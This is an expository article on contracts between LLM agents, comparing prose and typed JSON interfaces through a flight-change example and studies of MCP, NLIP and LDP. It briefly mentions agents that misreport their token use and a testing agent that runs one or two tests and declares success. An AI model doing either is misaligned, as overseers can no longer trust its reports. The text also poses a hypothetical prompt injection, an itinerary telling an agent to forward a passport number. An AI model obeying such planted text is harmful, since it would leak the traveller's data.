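# Interaction contracts between LLM agents: natural language versus typed interfaces

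## What two agents must agree on before one works for the other

An interaction contract is an agreement between two AI agents about a task that one carries out for the other. It covers the task's parameters, the data format, the expected output, the limits on the work, and what happens if the task fails. Developers can write the contract in ordinary language, which the receiving model interprets, in typed fields, which a program checks before any model acts on them, or in a mix of the two. Developers in the 1990s rarely had this choice because their software agents exchanged messages in formal languages and could understand little prose, whereas agents built on language models can read both.

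### Agents, messages and tool calls

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model decides what to do next and acts through tools or messages. According to *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the agent adds memory, planning, tools and the means to act on outside systems to the bare model. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent receives a goal as text, generates a plan, carries out part of it with a tool, reads the result and plans again.

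A model relies on ordinary software to look up the weather. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and the software runs the function. In an example from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools and data, the call names the function `get_weather` and gives one argument, `location`, with the value "New York". The reply is a short text that reports a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies. Both the call and the reply use JSON, a common text format for structured data, made of named fields and values.

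A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a message must contain and the values each may take. Under the Model Context Protocol, every tool comes with a schema for its input, which shows the model, for example, that `get_weather` requires a location. If a tool also has a schema for its output, its results must conform to it. Validation is a program's check that a message fits its schema.

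Another agent is harder to deal with than a tool because it makes its own decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation requires passing on authority and responsibility with the task, not just splitting a job into smaller ones. The sender may also know very little about the agent that receives them. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for delegation between agents that Google published in April 2025, assumes that the other agent is opaque. The sender gets a description of the agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but never sees the agent's tools, memory or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The two sides communicate in messages, which the A2A Project's *key concepts* defines as single turns between client and agent, made of parts that carry text or other data.

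An agent that delegates a task has little besides its messages to explain it. The receiving model fills in whatever they leave unspecified.

### A booking to change

Take an invented example. A traveller holds a flight booking and wants to fly on 4 May instead. The traveller's agent asks the airline's agent to move the booking to that date for at most $120 extra and to return the new itinerary. In a natural-language interface, where requests and replies are ordinary prose that the receiving model interprets, the request might read:

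> Please move booking K7Q2MD to 4 May. The traveller will pay at most $120 extra. Send back the new itinerary.

In a typed interface, requests and replies consist of named fields with declared types that a program can check:

```json
{
  "booking": "K7Q2MD",
  "new_date": "04/05",
  "max_extra_usd": 120,
  "reply_with": "itinerary"
}
```

The schema for this message might require text in `booking` and `new_date`, a number in `max_extra_usd`, and one of a few permitted words in `reply_with`. Validation would then reject a request with no booking code, or with "about a hundred" in `max_extra_usd`, before it reached the airline's model.

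The typed version specifies the date less clearly than the prose does, although it looks more exact. Most Americans read 04/05 as 5 April and most Britons as 4 May, and the schema accepts it whichever date is meant. The prose names the month, though neither version gives the year. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix. The schema can require year, month and day in that order, as in `2027-05-04`, which has only one reading.

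The $120 limit is harder to specify. Suppose the new fare is $95 higher, the airline charges $20 for the change, and taxes add $14. The change costs $115 without taxes, which is within the limit, and $129 with them, which is not. The phrase "at most $120 extra" doesn't settle whether taxes count, and neither does a field containing 120, because the declared type establishes only that the value is a number. The designer can add a true-or-false field, `taxes_included`, but each new field closes only a gap the designer foresaw. This one doesn't settle whether the airline's agent may pick a departure at five in the morning or a route with a stop in Denver, or whether the traveller accepts part of a refund as a voucher.

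Natural-language instructions can cover cases the designer did not foresee. The traveller's agent can add "ask me first if the only seats leave before seven" without anyone having to change a schema. But the airline's model may not read the sentence as the traveller meant it, and it will use its own judgement on anything the instructions leave out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that users who give agents vague instructions also hand over considerable authority about how to do the work.

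### The parts of a contract

Without explicit contracts, a model has to improvise message formats, arguments, permissions and recovery from errors whenever it deals with something outside itself. So argue Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. There is less agreement on how much a contract should contain. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gets by with a role name, the inputs an agent requires and the outputs it must produce. The idea comes from design by contract, a method in software engineering that attaches to each component the conditions that must hold before it runs and those that must hold afterwards. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, need seven parts, which they write as

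C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

for the input, the output, the skills the agent may use, the budgets for resources, the time limit, the criteria of success and the conditions that end the contract. The term "interaction contract" itself appears in Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, for an agreement about one delegation: what data passes across, how the results are combined, and what follows a timeout or a failure.

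In the flight example, the task parameters are the booking, the date and the price ceiling. The data format specifies how to write each one, and the error over 04/05 was in the format.

The expected output is an itinerary, but the traveller's agent also needs some way to tell that the job is done. Tomašev and colleagues would have an agent delegate only tasks whose outcome somebody can verify, and break up the rest until the pieces meet that test. A flight change meets it easily: look up the booking and read the date. Ye and Tan turn success into a sum. Each condition φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent has fulfilled the contract when the weights of the conditions it has met reach a threshold θ:

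Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Here 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Such a rule suits a market report that is good enough with one section missing. For the flight, θ would have to equal the sum of all the weights. If θ were lower, the airline's agent might succeed by moving the booking to the right day at three times the price. Song also requires outputs to separate verified facts from hypotheses, so that "seat confirmed" can be distinguished from "seat probably free".

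Limits cover money, time and permissions. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until a bill for $47,000 arrived. That money went on running the agents, so the flight contract must cap both what the agents consume while they work and what they may spend on the traveller's behalf. Formal notation helps with this but does not remove every ambiguity. In Ye and Tan's framework, consumption c respects a budget b as long as c ≤ b, but the contract counts as violated once c ≥ b. If the $120 were such a budget, a change that cost exactly $120 would both respect the budget and violate the contract.

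A permission can include a time limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that a human owner issues to an agent, for instance the right to trade up to $50,000 between two stated times, after which the right expires automatically. Limits on permissions must also hold when an agent delegates again. If the airline's agent passes the search for seats to a third agent, Song's rule lets the third agent do only what both the airline's agent and the original caller have the authority to do. So if the airline's agent can open every booking on the plane but the traveller has authority over only one, the third agent can open only that one. Software outside the models works out the permitted actions at each step, so an agent cannot grant a permission by asserting it in a message.

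Failure reports must identify the kind of failure. The Model Context Protocol separates errors in the structure of a request, which a model is less likely to be able to repair, from errors such as a date in the wrong format, which go back to the model so that it can correct the value and try again. In A2A, a task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and it can pause while the agent waits for more input or authorisation. Song insists on distinguishing a search that found no seats from one that never reached the seat database. An airline's agent that reports a timeout as "no seats on 4 May" has sent a valid reply that may be false. If the airline charges the card but its reply is lost, and the traveller's agent sends the request again, only an identifier that marks the request as a repeat prevents a second charge.

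Finally, the two agents must agree on who may change the contract's terms. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect both sides, with clauses for renegotiation when outside events intervene and for compensation when a task is cancelled. They expect LLM agents to discuss specifications and constraints in natural language before anyone accepts a formal bid. Song, who writes about agents inside companies, is stricter about authority. Only the owner of a contract may change it, and a program that tunes an agent may never alter the criteria used to judge the result. If the cheapest seat on 4 May costs $135 extra, Song's rule would let the airline's agent propose that charge, but the traveller's agent could accept it only if the traveller had given it that power. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also calls for contracts to distinguish actions that can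 be undone from those that can't. That matters here because the airline can release a seat it has held for an hour, but a traveller who gives up a seat on a full flight may not get it back.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine and unimportant tasks, the negotiating and checking may take more effort than the work justifies, and that an agent may then do better to skip them.

### Well formed, understood, followed

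A contract between two agents can address whether a message is well formed, whether the receiver understands it as the sender meant it, and whether both sides then follow the agreed steps. These questions are easy to confuse, but a contract addresses each by different means, and answering one well does not answer the others.

The form of a message is the easy part to check. A program can compare the message with its schema without using a model, and the result is the same every time. But this check can't show that the content is right. If the traveller's agent mishears the date and writes `2027-04-05`, the message still matches the schema.

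Understanding depends on what the two models take the words and numbers to mean, so *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats meaning as a separate layer above transport and syntax. People usually resolve doubts about meaning by asking. A contract can let agents do the same, and can even require the airline's agent to ask whether the $120 includes taxes whenever the answer would change what it does. Song distinguishes asking the caller to clear up an ambiguity from abstaining because evidence is missing and from escalating the decision to a responsible person. If the agent abstains when it should have asked, the traveller is left without a flight.

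*Soteria* (2026), a system that plans an agent's actions under formal rules and enforces those rules at run time, includes a rule about the order of steps. Before any call that cancels a reservation, the record must contain a call that looked up the same reservation. The rule applies however the calls are worded. For the flight change, the agents might agree that the airline's agent quotes a price, the traveller's agent confirms it, and only then does the airline charge the card. An agent could send valid messages, understand the request perfectly and still charge the card first. The two agents could also follow the agreed order and still book a seat for the wrong date, 5 April.

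### Five positions

Designers of agent systems take five positions on how to make these contracts. Some want agents to talk to each other in natural language, because language models already handle it and no list of fields anticipates everything. Others want typed parameters and outputs, so that a program can reject a bad request before anything happens. A third group compromises by standardising the envelope (the sender, task identifier and status) and leaving the payload (the message's content) free. A fourth would let the agents negotiate a format and then keep to it. A fifth puts the order of steps first, and would have software block any action that comes too early, whatever format the messages use.

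Sander and colleagues sort existing protocols partly along these lines, by whether the payload is conversation, structured data or both, and by whether the schema is fixed beforehand or can be negotiated while the agents run. These approaches can be combined. For example, an airline could use a typed field for the price, accept seat preferences in prose and fix the order of payment.

Their disagreements are largely about questions that experiments can address. Does a model do its task less well when it must answer in a required format? When work passes through several handoffs, the points at which one agent gives information or work to another, do fields preserve what the traveller wanted better than prose does? How often do two agents exchange valid messages but mean different things by $120? There is also the security problem of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text inside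 data as an instruction. Would typed fields help if the returned itinerary contained an instruction for the traveller's agent to forward a passport number? And if the booking ends up on the wrong day, would someone reading the exchange find the error faster in prose or in fields?

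## The case for natural language between agents

Suppose the airline replaces the field `max_extra_usd` in its booking system with two fields, one for the amount and one for the currency. Any traveller's agent that still sends the old field gets an error until somebody updates the agent. An agent that writes "at most $120 extra" in a sentence needs no update, because the airline's model can extract both the amount and the currency from it.

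Breakage of this kind is the main complaint against typed interfaces. Parties that share a data structure must use the same version of it, and it becomes harder to change as more parties share it. Developers also can't list in advance every task that one agent may need to give another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a product in which one Claude agent directs several others, makes this point about research. Each finding changes what is worth looking up next, so developers can't plan the steps beforehand.

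The receiver can already read prose. *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), a set of slides from the standards body Ecma International, contrasts people, who deal with banks, shops and restaurants in one common language, with their phones, which need a different app and protocol for each business.

### A model at each end

*Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication*, a set of slides by Verma, Bertino and colleagues (2026), describes the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a design for agents that talk mainly in prose. The slides explain it with the example of an agent that registers its address with a registrar, a service that keeps a directory of agents.

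The agent stores its address as a host name and a port number, while the registrar stores addresses as URLs. With a typed interface, both would have to send and accept the same structure. NLIP lets each keep its own storage format. The agent sends a sentence stating its host name and its port number, 1430. A language model at the registrar turns the sentence into a URL and stores it. The registrar then writes a new sentence from the stored record and sends it back. The agent translates that sentence into its own structure and compares the result with the original, which should reveal a changed port or a missing field.

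Verma and colleagues liken this to the way computers handle byte order. Different machines store the bytes of a number in opposite orders, so programs convert each number to an agreed order before sending it and convert it back on arrival. Prose would be the agreed format for agents. But the comparison makes NLIP seem more reliable than it is. Converting the bytes back always restores the original number, while a model's translation isn't guaranteed to preserve the original meaning, which is why the read-back matters.

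The benefit should come when one side upgrades. In the registrar example, the new version replaces each URL with a port, a protocol and a host address, and Verma and colleagues argue that no agent has to change anything. But the agent's sentence gave only a host and a port, so the registrar's model has to guess the protocol or request it. It had the same problem before the upgrade, since a full URL starts with the protocol. With prose, the two sides don't have to agree on a structure, but they still have to agree on which facts to send. Verma and colleagues accept this, and want the standards body to keep specifying what a registration must contain, such as the port, the server's name and the organisation that owns the agent, but let each side decide how to arrange those facts.

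In an example from Ecma's slides, an agent registers its name and address. The registrar's newer record format also has a field for whether the agent's operations are idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. The registrar asks about this, and the agent answers that it can't interpret the message. The registrar then records the operations as not idempotent and reads the whole record back, and the agent confirms it. A strict schema that required the new field would have rejected the registration. The registrar's guess is also the cautious one, but the agent's confirmation is weak evidence that it is correct, because the agent had just failed to understand the question.

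Ecma's general assembly adopted NLIP as a standard, ECMA-430, in December 2025. Ecma International (2025) published it with an explanatory guide and four companion standards, three on ways of carrying the messages and one on security. But the document by Verma and colleagues is only an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It appeared in February 2026 as the work of individuals, had no formal standing in the IETF's process, and was due to expire on 14 August 2026.

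The Ecma standard is also less purely linguistic than its name suggests. In Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), every message is a small JSON object with fields for the format, subformat and content. For the flight change, the format would be text, the subformat English, and the content the traveller's request. The content can also be JSON, program code, an image or a GPS position, but English text is the only kind that every conforming agent must support.

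### Briefing a subagent

NLIP is for agents that may belong to different organisations. Inside a single system, one agent often starts others and instructs them in prose. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the work and creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context (the text a model receives as input).

Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025) quotes some of the mistakes that the company reported in early versions of its multi-agent research system. Agents started fifty subagents for a simple question, searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted each other with updates. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* attributes other mistakes to vague briefs. One subagent researched the 2021 semiconductor shortage while two others repeated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Such mistakes can happen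 when a brief names a subject but does not specify a period or divide the work.

Anthropic's remedy was to write more prose for each subagent, which needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A lecture at UT Austin gives an example of such a brief, for finding out why a PDF of a schedule on a website is out of date. The subagent must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, without editing anything. It may search and read files in two named folders, but it must not search the rest of the home directory or redesign the build system. It must stop after finding one testable cause or after twelve minutes.

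The lecture presents this as a contract with four labelled fields, but only the labels are fixed. A schema could hold the twelve minutes, but it could not define "minimal", and a program checking the reply could not determine whether the fix was minimal. Some criteria are even harder to express as types. When Anthropic built a pair of agents, one to produce work and the other to grade it, the engineer first had to turn matters of taste into written criteria that the grader could apply reliably.

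The wording of a brief matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that an agent checking another's software may run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It advises against telling the agent to "make sure it works" and recommends instructing it to run the full test suite, report every failure and try inputs that ought to fail.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, so prose briefs are good enough to run a productive team. The test didn't include the same team working from typed briefs, so prose may or may not be better. Mistakes in a brief also waste a lot of tokens, because Anthropic found that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat does.

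### Choosing tools in prose

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) compares prose with JSON directly on a narrower job, in which a single model decides which tools to use. It replaces the usual JSON tool call with a list of YES or NO answers. The model reads a customer's message and a description of each tool, writes some reasoning, then lists every tool with YES or NO after it. An ordinary program runs each tool marked YES, and a further model call can then write the reply to the customer.

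Johnson and colleagues compared tool selection in JSON and in prose on ten models and two invented services: customer support for a music venue, with seven tools, and mental-health support, with eight. They ran sixteen test messages per service, each five times under two wordings of the prompt, and counted a trial as correct only if the model chose exactly the right tools. Average accuracy was 69.1% with JSON and 87.5% with prose, and every model did better with prose. Models with publicly available weights gained 26.1 points and closed models 10.6, perhaps because closed models get more training on structured calls. The prose replies were longer because they listed every tool, but the prose version used 31.4% fewer tokens overall because its prompt left out the bulky JSON definitions.

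The two modes differed in more than format. In the prose mode, the model chose tools in a separate step before anyone answered the customer, and it had to decide on every tool, so it could not overlook one. Johnson and colleagues list both differences as possible causes of the gain, alongside the burden of writing JSON, which had lowered accuracy on maths problems in earlier experiments. They did not test a JSON object with a true-or-false field for each tool, which would also force a decision on every one. A fixed list of names with YES or NO after each is also close to a typed interface, because a program parses it and it cannot express an unforeseen request.

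*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the experiment with its own code on 14 models. Prose again scored higher, 62.3% to 47.4%, and led on 11 of the models. The averages hide large differences between models and between the two studies.

| Model | JSON, Johnson and colleagues | Prose, Johnson and colleagues | JSON, Somma and colleagues | Prose, Somma and colleagues |
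|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 87% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 18.8% | 61.9% |

In the replication, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored nearly the same with prose and JSON, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which the data are incomplete, did far better with JSON. Two models that the table leaves out scored 0% in structured mode: Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling, and Qwen3-VL, which produced errors in 307 of 320 trials. Somma and colleagues counted any batch of 80 trials with 70 or more errors as a complete failure, so Qwen3-VL's few correct answers did not count. In prose, the two models scored 39.4% and 33.8%.

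Somma and colleagues report 93% fewer errors in prose (51 against 755), but the two failing models produced 627 of the 755. Excluding those two models lowers the average gain in accuracy from 14.9 points to about 9, and also excluding Claude Sonnet 4 lowers it to about 6.

Claude Sonnet 4's score of 18.8% is hard to believe as a measure of its ability, because the model had scored 85% on the same task nine months before the replication appeared. Johnson and colleagues called the model through Anthropic's own interface. In the replication, Somma and colleagues used a gateway and described the tools in OpenAI's format, and they suspect this integration caused the low score. A gateway that converts one company's tool calls into another's format can easily lose information. Conversion errors can't be the whole explanation, because the model's prose score also fell, from 94% to 61.9%. The set-ups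 must have differed in some other way too. Supporters of prose can fairly argue that plain text would survive a bad gateway, but that advantage lasts only until a developer repairs the gateway.

The token saving held up better. Somma and colleagues reported a saving of 25.2%, but they compared total use across 52 batches of trials in prose mode and 55 in structured mode. The saving per trial is closer to 21%.

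Neither study asked a model to supply any arguments. A tool for changing a flight needs a booking code and a date, and agents that delegate work have to pass on many such details. The library *nlt-tools* gets the arguments through a second exchange in plain language. Another library, *NDK-SDK*, has the model write the tool's name and its arguments on one line of text, and its developers tried this on five models with 29 requests each. Prose raised the share of correct tool choices from 88% to 98%, but the share of calls that succeeded in full rose only from 72% to 75%, a difference of four or five calls out of 145. The test is small and informal, but it suggests that much of the benefit is in choosing the tool, and that supplying the arguments remains as hard as before.

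In *HEART* (2026), each tool accepts a request in prose, translates it into arguments using its own schema and returns a structured result, so the model making the request never has to see the schema. On ToolBench, a benchmark for tool use, the system completed 75.1% of tasks with these tools and 16.1% without them. The test without them also removed the component that finds the right tool, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of prose requests alone.

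### The same policy in prose and in JSON

An agent also has to read terms that somebody else has set. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested whether the format of those terms matters. Their system checks a programmer's messages before they reach a coding agent and blocks any that contain passwords, personal data or company secrets. The model follows a 106-line plain-text policy with rules and twelve examples. Park and colleagues put the same content into JSON and ran both versions with the same model on 927 synthetic messages. The prose policy gave 96.8% correct decisions and the JSON policy 90.7%.

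They plausibly explain this by saying that models learn mostly from prose and may treat a JSON structure as data to read rather than instructions to follow. A phrase such as "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical" also conveys what the author is worried about, which a bare rule may not.

Other figures in the paper suggest a smaller gap. The prose policy stopped 96.5% of the sensitive messages and the JSON policy 92.7%, but the prose policy also wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones, against 1.3% for JSON. With 368 sensitive and 559 harmless messages, those rates come to 30 errors for prose and about 34 for JSON. The JSON policy's reported accuracy of 90.7% would mean about 86 errors, so most of the 6.1-point gap comes from some fifty errors that are not counted in either rate. Park and colleagues had also refined the policy in its prose form, which may have favoured prose.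 In both versions the model gave its verdict as a JSON object, so this is evidence for prose instructions with a typed reply.

### Ambiguity, variation and cost

Prose is ambiguous, and NLIP addresses this with a read-back. In another example from Ecma's slides, an agent states that it is idempotent, but the registrar's model records the opposite. The registrar reads its record back, the agent objects, and the registrar corrects the entry.

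The read-back works here because the registrar's record contained a definite wrong answer, which the read-back exposed. The flight change is harder to check this way. If the airline's agent replies that the traveller will pay at most $120 extra, the traveller's agent will agree, but the two may still differ about whether that includes taxes. If the airline's record had a field for taxes, its agent could have written "at most $120 extra, before taxes", and the traveller's agent could have corrected it. So a read-back catches the most misunderstandings when the private record behind it is more specific than the original sentence. NLIP lets each side decide how specific its record is. A read-back also checks only one exchange at a time, and Anthropic warns that information degrades with each further handoff.

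Errors can also be harder to notice with prose requests than with typed ones. When the airline changes its schema, an old typed request fails with an error that somebody will notice. An old prose request still goes through, and if the airline's model fills in a new field wrongly, everyone may miss the mistake until the day of the flight.

Variation between runs is a related worry, since a model may translate the same sentence differently each time. The evidence on this is poor. Johnson and colleagues found 70% less variance with prose than with JSON, but their figure pools different services and wordings, so it is little guide to whether a model reads the same request the same way twice. Somma and colleagues looked at repeated runs and found slightly more variance in prose than in structured mode (0.191 against 0.170). Even that comparison is doubtful, because a model that fails every time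 in structured mode has zero variance. Neither study measured how consistently a model turns a sentence into a record, the step NLIP depends on.

The delay from the extra model calls is easier to estimate. In Park and colleagues' test, a fairly small model took a median of 669 milliseconds to classify a message, and one call in twenty took about 2.4 seconds or more. An NLIP registration with a read-back could need four calls, two to write the sentences and two to interpret them. At the median speed, these would take about 2.7 seconds, while ordinary software does the same job almost instantly. A short sentence about a port number may take less time than a long policy, however. Verma and colleagues report little or no overhead and say NLIP often outperformed conventional registration, but they give no figures.

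How much extra work natural language creates depends on who receives the message. A registrar that only files addresses has to add a language model just to read messages written in prose. An airline's agent is already a language model and would have to read the request in either format, so prose adds little work at that stage. The extra work comes when the agent has to turn the sentence into a database entry or a payment, which is also when a misreading starts to cost the traveller money.

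## The case for typed parameters and outputs

With a typed form, the traveller's agent has to turn "at most $120 extra" into an entry for the airline's system before it sends the request. It is better placed to do this than the airline's model because it has the traveller's earlier messages and can ask the traveller whether the $120 includes taxes. If the agent sends a sentence instead, the airline's model has to do the conversion and guess anything the sentence leaves out.

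Validation can also stop a faulty request before the airline's agent has looked for a seat, held one or charged a card.

### A schema for the flight change

The airline first publishes a description of the request it accepts. In JSON Schema, the usual language for such descriptions, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "request_id": { "type": "string", "minLength": 16 },
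    "booking": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{6}$" },
    "new_date": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^20[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$",
      "description": "Local date of departure: year-month-day"
    },
    "max_extra_usd_cents": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 0,
      "description": "Most the traveller will pay for the change, including fare difference, fees and taxes"
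    },
    "earliest_departure": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]$",
      "description": "Local time, 24-hour clock"
    },
    "max_stops": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 2 },
    "refund_form": {
      "enum": ["original_payment", "voucher", "ask_first"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["request_id", "booking", "new_date",
    "max_extra_usd_cents", "earliest_departure",
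    "max_stops", "refund_form"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All seven fields are required, and the last line forbids any others. The price ceiling is in US cents, and its description specifies whether it includes taxes. The date pattern would accept `2027-02-31`, so the airline's software must also check that the date exists. JSON Schema has a built-in date format, but many validators ignore it unless a developer turns the check on. The option `ask_first` is for a traveller who hasn't decided about vouchers. Without it, a model that must fill in every field might invent an answer, which would pass validation.

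The reply has its own schema, with one form for success and two for failure:

```json
{
  "oneOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": { "const": "changed" },
        "itinerary": {
          "type": "array",
          "minItems": 1,
          "items": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "flight": { "type": "string" },
              "departs": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
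              "arrives": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" }
            },
            "required": ["flight", "departs", "arrives"]
          }
        },
        "charged_usd_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 }
      },
      "required": ["status", "itinerary", "charged_usd_cents"]
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": { "const": "fare_above_limit" },
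        "lowest_extra_usd_cents": { "type": "integer" }
      },
      "required": ["status", "lowest_extra_usd_cents"]
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": {
          "enum": ["no_seats", "booking_not_found",
            "change_not_allowed", "seat_search_failed"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["status"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Suppose the traveller's model writes "4 May" as the date. (Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, can make such errors rarer.) The airline's validator rejects the request and returns an error that identifies the field and the required pattern. The model reads the error, writes `2027-05-04` and tries again. The request passes, and the airline's agent finds a seat for $129 extra, taxes included. It returns `fare_above_limit` with the amount in cents, 12900. The traveller's software validates that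 reply too. The airline has charged nothing at this point, and the traveller's agent can then ask the traveller about the $9 above the limit.

If the airline's agent returns typed failures, ordinary software can choose the next step. After `seat_search_failed` it can wait and repeat the request, but after `booking_not_found` it has to go back to the traveller. If the agent described the failures in prose instead, a model would have to work out which of the two had happened.

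A JSON Schema describes one message at a time, so neither schema can check the charge against the limit in the request, or the departure date against the date requested. The traveller's software has to make both comparisons. Each takes a line or two of code, and comparing the dates would catch a booking for the wrong day that had passed validation at both ends.

Retries need care because a model may change a value just to get it accepted. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a sample error stating that a departure date must be in the future and that the current date is 08/08/2025. That date reads the same whether the day or the month comes first, but a message sent on 3 August would have been ambiguous. Even with a clear date, the model could satisfy the validator by changing either the year or the month, and only one of those changes may match what the traveller meant. After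 a rejection, the agent should therefore go back to the traveller's own words, and its software should cap the number of attempts.

### Tool definitions in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes most of this. Its main software libraries get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

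An airline can offer its agent over MCP as a tool named, for example, `change_flight`. When the traveller's software requests a list of tools, it gets each one's name, prose description and schemas. Both schemas above would fit in this list. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July version accepts any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, including the `oneOf` that separates success from failure. That version also permits conditional rules, so the airline could require an extra field only when the traveller chooses a voucher.

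Under the protocol, a server must validate every input, but a client only "should" validate structured results. The traveller's software could therefore comply without ever checking the itinerary.

If the traveller's agent sends `ask_first`, the airline's server can return a result marked `input_required` with its question attached. The traveller's software collects the answer and resends the original call with it. Before July, the server had to hold a connection open while it waited. Now the resent call contains everything the airline needs, so any of its servers can handle it.

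The question reaches the traveller as a small form. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) limits these forms to a flat set of text, number, yes-or-no and multiple-choice fields. The traveller can accept, decline or close the form, and the server gets a different reply for each. A server must not use a form to request passwords or payment credentials. For those, it has to send the traveller to a web page, so that a card number never passes through the model. This design assumes that a person will answer. If the traveller's agent could answer the airline's question alone, an ordinary typed error followed by a corrected call is simpler.

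MCP does not by itself prevent a second charge after a lost reply. When a connection breaks, the traveller's software must send the call again with a new message identifier, so the airline can't use that identifier to recognise the repeat. The schema above therefore has its own `request_id`, which stays the same when the software repeats a call.

### Deadlines and budgets in LDP

An input schema can hold any limit that its designer thinks of, but each designer will name and place the limits differently. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, complains that neither MCP nor A2A has a standard way to state a budget, a deadline or a criterion of success, and adds one to the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), a protocol for handing work between models. (Most of that paper concerns whether to trust agents' claims about their own quality.)

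An LDP delegation contract is sent with the task. In Prakash's example, one agent asks another to summarise a quarterly report in at most 300 words by 18:00 UTC on 15 March 2026, using no more than 6,000 tokens or spending more than $0.05. The contract also sets the response to a breach. Under `fail_closed`, the sender's software rejects the result, and under `fail_open` it accepts the result and logs the breach. If the second agent uses 8,200 tokens to produce the summary under `fail_closed`, the software raises an error with the code `CONTRACT_VIOLATED`. It keeps the summary, though, and the sender can still use it.

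Every LDP error belongs to one of seven categories and has a flag for whether a retry makes sense. After a transport failure, the sender should wait and try again. After a capability failure, it should pick another agent, and after a policy failure, such as an exceeded budget, it should refer the matter to somebody with the authority to decide. "Fare above limit" would fit as a code within the policy category, since sending the same request again would be pointless.

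Contracts add little overhead. Prakash measured a task message at 972 bytes without a contract and 1,497 with one. Validation took 0.45 microseconds per result, while a call to a model takes between half a second and five seconds. Validation is fast partly because the software only compares the result with the deadline and the budget. The success criteria are free text that no program evaluates, and the contract limits how many times agents may pass the task along, but nothing enforces that limit yet.

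A bigger weakness is that LDP checks the contract when the result comes back, after the agent has used the tokens. That is tolerable for a summary, but if the $120 limit for the flight were only in an LDP contract, the traveller's software would detect the breach after the airline had taken the money. An agent that doesn't support contracts ignores them, and one that does can misreport its token use. LDP's contracts are therefore good for auditing and for deciding what to do next, but a spending limit belongs in the request, where the airline's software can enforce it before payment.

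An earlier paper, *LDP* (Prakash, 2026), compares how many tokens small models use with typed and prose requests. It tested models of three to eight billion parameters on 20 tasks in each format. Prose took 1,215 tokens on average. A "semantic frame", a JSON object with fields for the type of task, the instruction and the expected output format, took 765, or 37% less, and a judging model rated the work about equally good. But a more generic JSON message in the style of A2A took 1,128, hardly less than prose, so the reduction did not come from using JSON alone. The semantic frame may have kept answers short by telling the model what sort of output to return, which a prose request can also do.

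When a typed message fails validation, LDP falls back to plain text. This keeps the conversation going, but the receiver then has to interpret prose from a sender that has already made a mistake. For a payment, rejecting the message would be safer.

### Calling tools and agents from code

Schemas take up room in a model's context. According to Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026), the definitions for dozens of tools can exceed 15,000 tokens, which the model receives again at every turn. Results also take up room, because each one normally passes through the model on its way to the next tool. In an example from Anthropic, an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into Salesforce. The model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens to a task that requires no reasoning.

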